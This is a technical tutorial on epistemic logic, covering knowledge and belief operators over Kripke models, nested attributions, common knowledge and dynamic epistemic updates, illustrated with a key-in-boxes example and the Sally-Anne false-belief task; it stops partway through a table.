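# Epistemic Logic for Nested Belief Attributions, and First-Order Formulas for What People Say Others Know

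## Knowledge and belief as operators over possible worlds

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. It adds symbols for "Ann knows that" and "Bob believes that" to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not", together with rules that determine when a formula containing them is true. Philosophers started the field, and computer scientists and economists later took it up because they often need to track what several parties know about a situation and about each other.

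The sentences it translates are belief reports: sentences about what some agent believes, knows, doubts or is unsure of. An agent can be a person, a company, a computer, or anything else to which a speaker attributes such a state. Take a key in one of several boxes, with Ann and Bob looking for it. Here are three belief reports about them:

- Ann knows the key is in box 1.
- Bob thinks Ann knows where the key is.
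- Bob knows someone has looked.

In "Ann knows the key is in box 1", "knows" introduces a plain statement about a key. In "Bob thinks Ann knows where the key is", "thinks" introduces another belief report, which itself contains a question ("where the key is"). In "Bob knows someone has looked", "knows" introduces a statement about an unspecified person. These sentences need different formal tools, but all of the tools depend on what "knows that" and "thinks that" contribute to a sentence.

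### Why "knows" has no truth table

"And" and "not" are truth-functional, meaning that the truth or falsity of the parts determines the truth or falsity of the whole. For example, if "the key is in box 1" and "the lid is shut" are both true, then "the key is in box 1 and the lid is shut" is true.

"Ann knows that" does not work this way, because adding it to a true sentence can give either a true or a false one. Suppose the key is in box 1 and comes from Leeds. Ann has seen the key in the box but does not know where it comes from. Then "Ann knows the key is in box 1" is true and "Ann knows the key comes from Leeds" is false, although both embedded sentences are true.

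If the embedded sentence is false, then nobody knows it, because nobody can know a falsehood. Linguists and philosophers call this property of the verb "knows" factivity. "Believes" is not factive. If the key is in box 1, Bob can believe that it is in box 2 and not believe that it is in the garden, though both locations are wrong.

| Embedded sentence | "It is not the case that" | "Ann knows that" | "Ann believes that" |
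|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true or false | true or false |
| false | true | false | true or false |

The actual facts about the key are therefore not enough to account for the two verbs. Epistemic logic also uses the alternatives that an agent's information leaves open.

### Where the treatment came from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) traces the formal study of the subject in its present form to Georg Henrik von Wright's work of 1951. Von Wright placed "known to be true", "known to be false" and "undecided" beside the modes of necessity and obligation, as Lindström and Segerberg recount in *Modal Logic and Philosophy*. In the 1940s, Rudolf Carnap had already proposed that a statement is necessary when it is true in every "state description", roughly a complete list of which simple sentences hold. This gives Ann and Bob the same possibilities, so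 it cannot represent a difference in what they know. Jaakko Hintikka and Stig Kanger added a relation between possibilities that can vary by agent and by situation. Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) became the founding text, and Saul Kripke gave the models the form that logicians use now. Hintikka preferred to speak of scenarios rather than "possible worlds", a phrase he called "a symptom of intellectual megalomania" in a passage that Hendricks and Symons (2006) quote in *Where's the Bridge?*. His complaint is fair, since a possible world in this literature is one complete way things could be, as far as the example describes them, and in a small example that may be just the location of a key.

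### The language and its models

The language starts from atomic sentences $p, q, \ldots$, simple statements whose inner structure does not matter for now. Here $p$ stands for "the key is in box 1". Every atomic sentence is a formula. If $\varphi$ ("phi") and $\psi$ ("psi") are formulas, then so are $\neg\varphi$ ("not $\varphi$"), $\varphi \wedge \psi$ ("$\varphi$ and $\psi$"), $K_a\varphi$ ("agent $a$ knows that $\varphi$") and $B_a\varphi$ ("agent $a$ believes that $\varphi$"). The subscript names the agent, here $a$ for Ann and $b$ for Bob. "Or" ($\vee$) and "if … then" ($\rightarrow$) can be defined from "not" and "and".

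$K$ and $B$ can apply to any formula, including one that already contains them. With only two boxes, "Ann knows where the key is" becomes $K_a p \vee K_a \neg p$, meaning that either she knows it is in box 1 or she knows it is not. "Bob thinks Ann knows where the key is" becomes $B_b(K_a p \vee K_a \neg p)$.

Van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, build a Kripke model out of three things:

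- a non-empty set of possible worlds;
- for each agent $a$, an accessibility relation $R_a$, which links a world $w$ to every world that agent $a$ cannot rule out when in $w$;
- a valuation, which lists the atomic sentences that are true at each world.

Truth is always truth at a world. An atomic sentence is true at $w$ if the valuation lists it there, and "not" and "and" behave as usual. The clause for knowledge is the only new one. In symbols, with $M, w \models \varphi$ for "$\varphi$ is true at world $w$ of model $M$":

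$$M, w \models K_a\varphi \quad\text{iff}\quad M, v \models \varphi \text{ for every } v \text{ such that } w R_a v$$

Ann knows that $\varphi$ at $w$ if and only if $\varphi$ is true at every world she cannot rule out at $w$. The clause for $B_a$ has the same form, with a relation for belief in place of the one for knowledge. *Beyond knowing that* (Wang 2016) sums up Hintikka's notion of knowledge as the elimination of uncertainty. In the clause for knowledge, this means that the fewer worlds $R_a$ leaves open, the more Ann knows.

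### Two boxes, two people

Suppose there are exactly two boxes and the key is in box 1. Ann has looked and Bob has not. Two worlds are enough to model this. The key is in box 1 at $w_1$, so $p$ is true there, and in box 2 at $w_2$, so $p$ is false there. The actual world is $w_1$.

Ann's relation links $w_1$ only to itself and $w_2$ only to itself, because in either world she has looked and knows which one she is in. Bob's relation links each world to both, because nothing he has seen lets him tell the two apart.

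Now take three formulas at $w_1$.

The formula $K_a p$ ("Ann knows the key is in box 1") is true because $p$ is true in $w_1$, the only world Ann cannot rule out.

The formula $\neg K_b p$ ("Bob does not know the key is in box 1") is true. Bob cannot rule out $w_1$ or $w_2$, so $K_b p$ would be true only if $p$ were true at both, and $p$ is false at $w_2$.

The formula $\neg K_b \neg p$ means that Bob does not know $p$ to be false, or in other words that he considers it possible that the key is in box 1. $K_b \neg p$ would be true only if $\neg p$ were true at both worlds. Since $\neg p$ is false at $w_1$, $K_b \neg p$ is false, and Bob does consider $p$ possible. In general, $\neg K_b \neg\varphi$ is true when $\varphi$ is true in at least one world that Bob cannot rule out. Logicians use this form so often that they abbreviate it as $M_b\varphi$ or $\hat{K}_b\varphi$.

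The table has the values at both worlds, with a few related formulas.

| Formula | Reading | At $w_1$ | At $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K_a p$ | Ann knows it is in box 1 | true | false |
| $K_a p \vee K_a\neg p$ | Ann knows which box | true | true |
| $K_b p$ | Bob knows it is in box 1 | false | false |
| $\neg K_b\neg p$ | Bob considers box 1 possible | true | true |
| $K_b(p \vee \neg p)$ | Bob knows it is in one box or the other | true | true |
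| $K_b p \vee K_b\neg p$ | Bob knows which box | false | false |

The two bottom rows differ only in where the "or" stands, and this matters for Bob. He knows that the key is in one of the boxes, but he doesn't know which one.

"Considers possible" is also weaker here than in ordinary English. Ann, who knows that the key is in box 1, still considers that possible, because the key is there in the only world she cannot rule out. Saying that Bob is unsure whether $p$ requires the conjunction $\neg K_b p \wedge \neg K_b\neg p$.

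A model with $n$ independent facts can have up to $2^n$ worlds. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a woman named Zoe can hear the yard but not see it. The yard may contain a hen that clucks constantly, a dog that never barks, both, or neither. These two yes-or-no facts give four worlds, and Zoe's relation links worlds that agree about the hen, whether or not they agree about the dog.

The model assumes that looking in a box rules out the world where the key is elsewhere. A sceptic could add a third world, in which Ann is dreaming and the key is still in box 2, and if $R_a$ linked $w_1$ to it, she would no longer know where the key is. Hendricks and Symons call leaving out such worlds "forcing", and they point out that informal theories of knowledge do the same by including only "relevant" possibilities. The semantics therefore gives the consequences of a choice about which possibilities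 count, but it does not justify that choice.

### Five axioms and what they require of the relation

So far the accessibility relation can be any relation. Logicians restrict it with axioms, which are general principles about knowledge or belief. Each of the five best-known axioms corresponds to a simple condition on the relation, except K, which requires none. An axiom holds in every model built on a given pattern of links exactly when the pattern meets the axiom's condition. In the table, $\varphi$ and $\psi$ stand for any formulas.

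| Axiom | Formula | In words | Condition on $R_a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | $K_a(\varphi\rightarrow\psi)\rightarrow(K_a\varphi\rightarrow K_a\psi)$ | If Ann knows that $\varphi$ implies $\psi$, and knows $\varphi$, she knows $\psi$ | none |
| T | $K_a\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$ | What Ann knows is true | reflexive: every world has a link to itself |
| D | $K_a\varphi\rightarrow\neg K_a\neg\varphi$ | Ann never knows both a statement and its negation | serial: every world has a link to at least one world |
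| 4 | $K_a\varphi\rightarrow K_aK_a\varphi$ | If Ann knows something, she knows that she knows it | transitive: links from $w$ to $v$ and from $v$ to $u$ bring a link from $w$ to $u$ |
| 5 | $\neg K_a\varphi\rightarrow K_a\neg K_a\varphi$ | If Ann does not know something, she knows that she does not | Euclidean: links from $w$ to $v$ and from $w$ to $u$ bring a link from $v$ to $u$ |

The same schemes apply to belief, with $B_a$ for $K_a$. Axioms 4 and 5 are the introspection axioms.

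K follows from the truth clause without any condition on the accessibility relation, so anyone who uses Kripke models must accept it. If $\varphi\rightarrow\psi$ and $\varphi$ are both true at every world Ann cannot rule out, then $\psi$ is also true at all of those worlds.

T formalizes factivity. If every world has a link to itself, then whatever is true at all the worlds Ann cannot rule out is true at the actual world. The condition is also necessary for T. Suppose some world $w$ has no link to itself, and let $p$ be true everywhere except at $w$. Then $K_a p$ is true at $w$ but $p$ is false there, so T fails.

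Without D's condition, a world could have no outgoing links. Every statement would then count as true at every accessible world, because there would be no accessible world where it was false. At that world, the agent would know or believe every statement, including contradictions.

For axiom 4, suppose Ann knows $\varphi$ at $w$, and that she has a link from $w$ to $v$ and another from $v$ to $u$. By transitivity, she also has a link from $w$ to $u$, so $\varphi$ is true at $u$. This holds for every $u$ linked from $v$, so she knows $\varphi$ at $v$. Since $v$ could be any world she cannot rule out at $w$, she knows at $w$ that she knows $\varphi$.

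Axiom 5 follows from the Euclidean condition. Suppose Ann does not know $\varphi$ at $w$. Then there is a link from $w$ to some world $u$ where $\varphi$ is false. Let $v$ be any world that she cannot rule out at $w$. The Euclidean condition gives a link from $v$ to $u$, so she does not know $\varphi$ at $v$ either. Since this holds for every such $v$, she knows at $w$ that she does not know $\varphi$.

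### S5 for knowledge, KD45 for belief

The logic S5 consists of axioms K, T and 5, propositional logic, and a rule that agents know every logical truth. Writers often list axiom 4 as well, but it follows from the others. If every world is linked to itself and the relation is Euclidean, a link from $w$ to $v$ implies a link from $v$ to $w$, and transitivity then follows. A relation that is reflexive, symmetric and transitive is an equivalence relation. It sorts the worlds into groups, and the agent cannot tell apart the worlds within a group. In the two-box example, Ann's relation makes two groups of one world each, and Bob's makes one group of two.

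This suits any case in which an agent's knowledge comes from what it can observe. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the example of two processors and three variables $x$, $y$ and $z$, each either 0 or 1. One processor reads $x$ and $y$, and the other reads $y$ and $z$. A processor's relation links two worlds whenever the values it can read are the same in both. For the processor that cannot read $z$, the eight worlds therefore fall into four pairs. All the axioms of S5 hold, because having the same readings is an equivalence relation whatever the readings are. Bob, outside the boxes, is like a processor that can read none of the variables.

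S5 describes an idealised knower who has a complete overview of her own evidence and no limit on her reasoning. Many philosophers reject axiom 5 for human beings, some reject 4, and nobody draws every consequence of what they know. Fewer philosophers reject T, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as broadly accepted. When people claim to know something and later admit they were wrong, T implies that they never knew it.

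Belief cannot satisfy T, because beliefs can be false. Suppose a friend tells Bob that the key is in box 2, and Bob trusts the friend, but the key is still in box 1. Bob's belief relation now links $w_1$ to $w_2$ and $w_2$ to itself, and has no other links. At $w_1$ his beliefs leave open only $w_2$, so $B_b\neg p$ is true at $w_1$ even though $p$ is also true there. The relation is not reflexive, because $w_1$ has no link to itself, but it does meet the conditions for D, 4 and 5. These three axioms and K make up KD45, the usual logic of belief. D is a weaker substitute for T that requires Bob's beliefs to be consistent but not true. Some logicians drop D as well and use K45, and *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I* mentions both systems as usual choices.

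KD45 has the realistic consequence that Bob, who is wrong about the key, also believes that he is not wrong about anything. The Euclidean condition gives every world that his beliefs leave open a link to itself, as $w_2$ has here, so everything he believes is true at each of those worlds.

Combining the two logics for a single agent takes more care. The obvious bridge is $K_a\varphi\rightarrow B_a\varphi$, which means that an agent believes whatever she knows. With axiom 5 for knowledge and D for belief, it has an awkward consequence, which Voorbraak published in 1993. If Bob believes that he knows $\varphi$, then he does know $\varphi$. To see why, suppose Bob does not know $\varphi$. By axiom 5, he knows that he does not know it, so by the bridge he believes that he does not know it. By D, he then cannot also believe that he knows it.

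- By axiom 5, he knows that he does not know it: $K_b\neg K_b\varphi$.
- By the bridge, he believes that he does not know it: $B_b\neg K_b\varphi$.
- By D, he does not also believe that he does know it: $\neg B_bK_b\varphi$.

By contraposition, if Bob believes that he knows $\varphi$, then he does know it, and by T it is true. The ordinary report "Bob thinks he knows the key is in box 2, and it isn't there" is then a contradiction, even though the Bob who trusted his friend would surely say that he knows the key is in box 2. If one adds the principle that people believe they know whatever they believe, then belief and knowledge become the same thing. The least disruptive fix is probably to limit the bridge to formulas that contain no $K$ or $B$, as Halpern did in 1996, since the second step of the argument applies it to a formula about Bob's own knowledge.

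### Objects, predicates and quantifiers

The report "Bob knows someone has looked" still has no proper formula. A single letter $q$ could stand for "someone has looked" for some purposes, but it would hide that this follows from "Ann has looked". First-order logic can show this because it represents the internal structure of atomic sentences.

First-order logic starts from a domain of objects, which here contains Ann, Bob, the key and the two boxes. Names such as $\mathit{ann}$, $\mathit{key}$ and $\mathit{box}_1$ pick out particular objects. Predicates stand for properties and relations, such as $\mathit{Looked}(x)$ for "$x$ has looked", $\mathit{Box}(x)$ for "$x$ is a box" and $\mathit{In}(x,y)$ for "$x$ is in $y$". Each possible world now specifies which objects, or pairs of objects, each predicate applies to, instead of just listing the true sentences. The old $p$ becomes $\mathit{In}(\mathit{key},\mathit{box}_1)$,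 which is true at $w_1$ because $\mathit{In}$ applies there to the pair of the key and box 1.

The letters $x$ and $y$ are variables, and they work like pronouns: $\mathit{Looked}(x)$ is neither true nor false until something fixes which object $x$ stands for. The quantifiers remove the need to fix it:

- $\exists x\,\varphi$ ("for some $x$, $\varphi$") is true at a world if $\varphi$ is true there for at least one choice of object as the value of $x$.
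- $\forall x\,\varphi$ ("for every $x$, $\varphi$") is true at a world if $\varphi$ is true there for every choice.

"The key is in some box" is $\exists x(\mathit{Box}(x)\wedge \mathit{In}(\mathit{key},x))$, which is true at $w_1$ because the key is in box 1. "The key is in every box" is $\forall x(\mathit{Box}(x)\rightarrow \mathit{In}(\mathit{key},x))$, which is false at $w_1$ because the key is not in box 2. "Some" goes with "and", while "every" goes with "if … then", and swapping the connectives is a common mistake. The formula $\forall x(\mathit{Box}(x)\wedge \mathit{In}(\mathit{key},x))$ would require Ann to be a box, and $\exists x(\mathit{Box}(x)\rightarrow \mathit{In}(\mathit{key},x))$ is true no matter where the key is, because Ann is not a box.

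Each quantifier can be defined in terms of the other. "Some $x$ has looked" means "it is not the case that every $x$ has failed to look", or $\neg\forall x\neg\mathit{Looked}(x)$. This has the same pattern as $\neg K_b\neg$ because $K_b$ is in effect an "every" that ranges over worlds, and "considers possible" is the matching "some".

The scope of an operator or quantifier is the part of a formula it governs. In "Bob knows someone has looked", $K_b\exists x\,\mathit{Looked}(x)$, the quantifier is within the scope of $K_b$. The formula is true when every world that Bob cannot rule out contains someone who has looked, though not necessarily the same person in each. With the order reversed, $\exists x K_b\mathit{Looked}(x)$ is true when there is a particular person who Bob knows has looked.

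## Beliefs about beliefs: how nested formulas get their truth values

The scope of Bob's operator contains a quantifier in $K_b\exists x\,\mathit{Looked}(x)$ and Ann's operator in $K_bK_a p$, "Bob knows that Ann knows the key is in box 1". The second formula is a nested attribution, a report of an attitude towards an attitude. Its nesting depth is two because it has two attitude operators, one inside the other.

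The truth clause for $K$ applies to any formula, so it already covers this one. $K_bK_a p$ is true at a world $w$ if $K_a p$ is true at every world $v$ that Bob cannot rule out at $w$. At each such $v$, $K_a p$ is true if $p$ is true at every world $u$ that Ann cannot rule out at $v$. Together:

$$M,w\models K_bK_a p \quad\text{iff}\quad M,u\models p \text{ for all } v, u \text{ such that } wR_bv \text{ and } vR_au$$

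Evaluating the formula means following one of Bob's links, then one of Ann's, and checking $p$ at the end. The formula is true if $p$ is true at the end of every such path, and false otherwise. Each additional operator adds one step to the path, and the steps follow the operators from left to right.

Ann's link starts at $v$, not $w$, so the formula depends on what Ann would know in each situation Bob considers possible. Ann can therefore know where the key is without Bob knowing that she does.

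### Four worlds: did Ann look?

The earlier two-world model assumes Bob is certain that Ann knows where the key is, because both of its worlds are ones in which she looked. Suppose instead that Ann spent a minute alone with the boxes and Bob doesn't know whether she opened one. The model now needs four worlds, each named by the position of the key and L for "Ann looked" or N for "Ann did not look".

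| World | Key | Ann looked | Worlds Ann cannot rule out | Worlds Bob cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1L$ | box 1 | yes | $1L$ | all four |
| $2L$ | box 2 | yes | $2L$ | all four |
| $1N$ | box 1 | no | $1N$, $2N$ | all four |
| $2N$ | box 2 | no | $1N$, $2N$ | all four |

As before, $p$ means that the key is in box 1, so it is true at $1L$ and $1N$. The actual world is $1L$.

$K_a p$ is true at $1L$, for the same reason as at $w_1$ in the two-world model.

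$K_a\neg K_b p$, "Ann knows that Bob does not know the key is in box 1", is also true. Ann's only link leads back to $1L$. From there Bob has a link to $2L$, where $p$ is false, so $\neg K_b p$ is true at $1L$.

$K_b(K_a p\vee K_a\neg p)$, "Bob knows that Ann knows which box the key is in", is false if the formula in parentheses is false at even one world Bob has a link to. Bob has a link to $1N$, and it is false there. At $1N$, Ann has links to both $1N$ and $2N$, so she knows neither that the key is in box 1 nor that it isn't.

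Now suppose Bob watched Ann look, and she saw him watching. Neither can then consider $1N$ or $2N$ possible, and the model shrinks to $1L$ and $2L$. At both worlds Ann knows which box holds the key, so Bob knows that she knows. He still can't tell the two worlds apart, so he doesn't know what she knows.

| Formula at $1L$ | Reading | Bob unsure whether she looked | Bob watched her look |
|---|---|---|---|
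| $K_a\neg K_b p$ | Ann knows Bob does not know it is in box 1 | true | true |
| $K_b(K_a p\vee K_a\neg p)$ | Bob knows that Ann knows which box | false | true |
| $K_bK_a p$ | Bob knows that Ann knows it is in box 1 | false | false |
| $K_b\neg K_a p$ | Bob knows that Ann does not know it is in box 1 | false | false |
| $K_aK_b(K_a p\vee K_a\neg p)$ | Ann knows that Bob knows that she knows which box | false | true |

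In both cases, $K_bK_a p$ and $K_b\neg K_a p$ are false. "Bob does not know that Ann knows" is therefore weaker than "Bob knows that Ann does not know". An English speaker who says "Bob doesn't think Ann knows" may well mean the stronger claim.

$1L$ and $1N$ agree about the key and differ only in Ann's links. Models of several agents often need such duplicates. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two agents both know $p$, but one of them does not know that the other does. The key story has the same model if Bob has also looked in the boxes and Ann knows that he has. Bob then confuses $1L$ only with $1N$, and Ann confuses $1N$ with $2N$. If $1L$ and $1N$ were merged, Ann would no longer know $p$. No fixed finite number of worlds is enough for every nested formula.

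### What follows from a nested report

If Bob knows that Ann knows the key is in box 1, then Bob knows it too:

1. $K_a p\rightarrow p$, by axiom T.
2. $K_b(K_a p\rightarrow p)$, because agents know every logical truth.
3. $K_bK_a p\rightarrow K_b p$, by axiom K.

Hintikka called this the transmissibility of knowledge, as Bolander recounts in *Seeing is Believing*. It explains why $K_bK_a p$ stayed false after Bob watched Ann look. If the formula had been true, Bob would have known where the key was.

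Belief does not transmit in this way, because $B_a p\rightarrow p$ is not an axiom and the derivation fails at its first line. For a counterexample, let Bob's beliefs leave open only a world where the key is in box 2, and let Ann's beliefs at that world leave open only one where it is in box 1. Then $B_bB_a p$ is true and $B_b p$ is false. The two verbs can also mix:

| Report | Formula | What Bob must think about $p$ | Must $p$ be true? |
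|---|---|---|---|
| Bob knows that Ann knows | $K_bK_a p$ | he knows it | yes |
| Bob thinks that Ann knows | $B_bK_a p$ | he believes it | no |
| Bob knows that Ann thinks | $K_bB_a p$ | nothing follows | no |
| Bob thinks that Ann thinks | $B_bB_a p$ | nothing follows | no |

"Bob thinks that Ann knows" implies that Bob believes $p$, because $K_a p\rightarrow p$ is a logical truth and Bob believes all logical truths in this logic. But he may be wrong about Ann, in which case $p$, the claim about the key, may be true or false.

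If belief did transmit, nobody could attribute a false belief to anyone. Say Bob believes the key is in box 1 and also believes that Ann believes it isn't there. Transmission would make him believe it isn't there, and axiom D rules out holding both beliefs. Bolander points out that the converse principle, $B_b\varphi\rightarrow B_bB_a\varphi$, is just as damaging. It describes someone who assumes that everyone else shares his beliefs and who therefore cannot represent a disagreement either.

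In S5, repeating one agent's operator adds nothing. $K_aK_a p$ is equivalent to $K_a p$ by axioms 4 and T, and $K_a\neg K_a p$ is equivalent to $\neg K_a p$ by axioms 5 and T. "Ann knows that she does not know that she knows $p$" therefore reduces to "Ann does not know $p$". This holds because Ann's links never leave her group of indistinguishable worlds, however many one follows. Repeated belief operators reduce in the same way in KD45. These reductions depend on the introspection axioms, 4 and 5, and it is disputed whether knowing something implies knowing that one knows it.

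Alternating between agents is different, because Bob's links can lead out of Ann's group and vice versa. Suppose Bob has looked in the boxes and Ann has not, but she knows he looked. Bob texts her the location over a bad connection, and she texts back to confirm.

| World | Key | Bob's text | Ann's reply | Confused with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m_0$ | box 1 | arrives | arrives | $m_1$, by Ann |
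| $m_1$ | box 1 | arrives | does not arrive | $m_0$, by Ann; $m_2$, by Bob |
| $m_2$ | box 1 | does not arrive | none | $m_1$, by Bob; $m_3$, by Ann |
| $m_3$ | box 2 | does not arrive | none | $m_2$, by Ann |

At $m_0$ both texts have arrived. Ann knows the key is in box 1, and Bob, who has her reply, knows that she knows. But $K_aK_bK_a p$ is false, because Ann's link to $m_1$, then Bob's link to $m_2$, then Ann's link to $m_3$ lead to a world where the key is in box 2. Each text that arrives adds one layer of knowledge, so if Bob's confirmation that he got the reply also arrived, this formula would be true and the next one, $K_bK_aK_bK_a p$, would be false.

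### Common knowledge

No number of texts gives Ann and Bob common knowledge of where the key is. A statement is common knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without limit. A single formula made only of $K$s, "and" and "not" cannot express this, because it has a finite depth, so logicians add a new operator, $C$. In Baltag, Moss and Solecki (2022), *Logics for Epistemic Actions*, the clause uses chains of links:

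$$M,w\models C\varphi \quad\text{iff}\quad M,v\models\varphi \text{ for every } v \text{ at the end of a finite chain of links from } w$$

The links in a chain can belong to any members of the group in any order, and a chain can have no links, so $\varphi$ must be true at $w$ itself. In the texting example, a chain leads from $m_0$ to $m_3$, and further replies only make it longer. In the four-world model, by contrast, it is common knowledge that Bob does not know where the key is, because this is true at all four worlds.

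The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1969 that social conventions depend on common knowledge. Each driver at a crossing has to know that red means stop, that the other drivers know this, and that they know everyone else does too. People easily gain common knowledge of something that happens in front of all of them. If Bob says "it's in box 1" to Ann's face, and she trusts him, the location becomes common knowledge at once.

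### A truth that Ann cannot know

At $1N$ the key is in box 1 and Ann has not looked, so the formula $p\wedge\neg K_a p$, "the key is in box 1 and Ann does not know it", is true. Logicians call this a Moore sentence, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. Ann cannot know it. Suppose that she did:

1. $K_a(p\wedge\neg K_a p)$, the supposition.
2. $K_a p$ and $K_a\neg K_a p$, because whoever knows a conjunction knows both halves.
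3. $\neg K_a p$, from $K_a\neg K_a p$ by axiom T.

Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other. The argument uses only axioms K and T, so giving up introspection does not avoid the contradiction. Bob, however, knows the whole sentence if he has looked and knows that Ann hasn't.

A public announcement is an event in which everyone hears something true from a source they all trust, and everyone sees that the others have heard it. It deletes from the model every world where the announced sentence is false. Suppose the model has just two worlds, $1N$ and $2N$, which Ann cannot tell apart, and Bob announces "the key is in box 1 and you don't know it". The sentence is false at $2N$, so only $1N$ remains, and there Ann knows that the key is in box 1. Bob's sentence was true when he announced it, but the announcement made it false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* gives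 a similar example, in which a man tells a friend that he plays the cello and that she doesn't know it. If he repeats the sentence, she can fairly accuse him of lying.

Fitch's paradox uses the same argument. Suppose that every truth is knowable, and that $p$ is a truth nobody knows. Then "$p$, and nobody knows it" is also true, so it must be knowable. But nobody can know it, for the same reason that Ann can't know her Moore sentence. Anyone who holds that all truths are knowable therefore seems forced to say that all truths are already known. Johan van Benthem suggested reading "knowable" as "known after some announcement". On this reading, the location of the key is knowable, since someone can announce it, but the Moore sentence is not. That seems right in both cases, though it gives up the claim that every truth is knowable.

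### Events as small Kripke models

Deleting worlds is enough to model an announcement that everybody hears, but not a glance that only Ann knows about, because the glance changes what she knows and what Bob must consider possible in different ways. Dynamic epistemic logic studies how such events change a Kripke model. Its most widely used method comes from a 1998 conference paper by Baltag, Moss and Solecki, of which *Logics for Epistemic Actions* is the long version. The method treats uncertainty about what has just happened in the same way as uncertainty about how things are.

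An event model has these parts:

- a finite set of events that may be taking place;
- for each agent, a relation that links an event to the events that agent cannot rule out when it happens;
- for each event, a precondition, a formula that must be true for the event to be possible;
- for each event, a postcondition, which lists the facts that the event changes (later authors added this part).

The product update combines the event model with the Kripke model of the situation before the event. The new worlds are pairs $(w,e)$ of an old world $w$ and an event $e$ whose precondition is true at $w$. An agent has a link from $(w,e)$ to $(v,f)$ exactly when she has one from $w$ to $v$ and one from $e$ to $f$. The facts at $(w,e)$ are those at $w$, except where the postcondition of $e$ changes them.

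This produces the four-world model of Ann and Bob. The initial model has two worlds, key in box 1 and key in box 2, which neither of them can tell apart. Three events are possible: Ann looks and finds the key in box 1 (precondition $p$), she looks and finds it in box 2 (precondition $\neg p$), or she does not look (no precondition). Only Ann can tell these events apart. Two of the six pairs of a world and an event fail their preconditions, leaving $1L$, $2L$, $1N$ and $2N$. Ann is uncertain only between $1N$ and $2N$, because she could not tell the two positions apart beforehand and not looking gave her no new information. Bob has links between all four worlds. If he watches her look, his links join only the two events in which she looks, and the update gives the smaller model.

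This event model is standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Ann may have peeked at Bob's playing card while he was out of the room, and *Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) uses one in which Anne may or may not read a letter. The event model can stay the same whatever Bob knew beforehand. If he already knows that the key is in box 1, the update rules out, for him, the possibility that Ann found it in box 2.

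A private message can leave the people who don't receive it with a false belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016), agent $a$ learns $p$ in complete secrecy. The model has one event that reveals $p$ and one in which nothing happens. When the first event occurs, $a$ considers only that event possible, while everyone else considers only the second possible. After the update, $a$ knows $p$, and the others believe that nobody's knowledge has changed.

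### The marble and the basket

The Sally-Anne task has the same structure, with a physical change instead of a message. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner developed this kind of test in 1983 to find out whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to a box while Sally is away, and then Sally comes back. The experimenter asks the child where Sally believes the marble is. The right answer is "in the basket", and children under four generally get it wrong.

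Bolander's aim was a computation that a robot could use to answer the question. Just before Anne moves the marble there is one world, $w$. The marble is in the basket there, and both women have a link from $w$ to itself, so its location is common belief (the same notion as common knowledge, with belief links). Anne's action is this event model:

| Event | What happens | Precondition | Postcondition | Anne's link | Sally's link |
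|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e_0$ (actual) | Anne moves the marble | none | in the box, not in the basket | to $e_0$ | to $e_1$ |
| $e_1$ | nothing | none | none | to $e_1$ | to $e_1$ |

Sally's link from $e_0$ to $e_1$ means that while Anne is moving the marble, Sally takes it that nothing is happening. Pairing the one world with the two events gives two new worlds:

| World | Marble | Anne's link | Sally's link |
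|---|---|---|---|
| $(w,e_0)$ (actual) | in the box | to $(w,e_0)$ | to $(w,e_1)$ |
| $(w,e_1)$ | in the basket | to $(w,e_1)$ | to $(w,e_1)$ |

Let $t$ stand for "the marble is in the basket", which is false at the actual world. Sally's only link from there leads to $(w,e_1)$, where $t$ is true, so $B_{\mathit{Sally}}\,t$ is true and her belief is false. $B_{\mathit{Anne}}B_{\mathit{Sally}}\,t$ is true because Anne's link leads back to the actual world, and Sally's link leads from there to $(w,e_1)$. Anne therefore believes that Sally believes the marble is in the basket. $B_{\mathit{Sally}}B_{\mathit{Anne}}\,t$ is also true, because Anne's link from $(w,e_1)$ leads back to the same world. Sally is therefore wrong about Anne's belief as well as about the marble. The model also determines the truth values of formulas with more layers of belief.

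Psychologists call this a first-order task because the child has to attribute one belief to Sally. But the formula for the state of a child who passes, $B_{\mathit{child}}B_{\mathit{Sally}}\,t$, has depth two, since the child's own belief also counts as an operator.

Logicians have reached the same answer with other methods. *Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in False-Belief Tasks* (2013) has the reasoner take Sally's point of view and apply a principle of inertia, by which a belief persists over time unless the person comes to believe otherwise. It uses no event models. *Towards Symbolic Factual Change in DEL* (2019) encodes the whole story in two yes-or-no variables, one for Sally's presence and one for the marble's position.

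### Who is watching whom

Bolander found a flaw in his first version. In it, Sally's leaving and returning only make the sentence "Sally is in the room" false and then true again, and the event model for moving the marble doesn't depend on that sentence. If both steps are removed, Sally watches Anne move the marble, but the computation still ends with Sally believing that it is in the basket. The mistake is that the links in the event model already contain the fact that Sally isn't looking. That fact belongs to the situation, and the story step is only "Anne transfers the marble to the box".

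His repair adds atomic sentences of the form "$i$ sees $j$", meaning that agent $i$ observes whatever agent $j$ does, and puts conditions on the links in event models. While Anne moves the marble, Sally's link from $e_0$ goes back to $e_0$ if "Sally sees Anne" is true, and to $e_1$ if it is false. One general action, "agent $i$ makes $\varphi$ true", covers every physical step in such stories, and a second covers changes in who sees whom. Each needs two events, whatever the number of agents $n$, while ordinary event models would need $2^{n-1}+1$, which is 513 for ten agents.

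In the second-order chocolate task, John puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. Mary then moves the chocolate to a box, not noticing that John is watching through the window. The question is where Mary believes that John believes the chocolate is.

Just before Mary moves it, the chocolate is in the drawer and everybody believes so. At the actual world John sees Mary, but Mary's only link leads to a world where he does not. Applying "Mary moves the chocolate" gives three worlds that matter:

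| World | Chocolate | John sees Mary | John's link | Mary's link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ (actual) | box | yes | to $u_0$ | to $u_1$ |
| $u_1$ | box | no | to $u_2$ | to $u_1$ |
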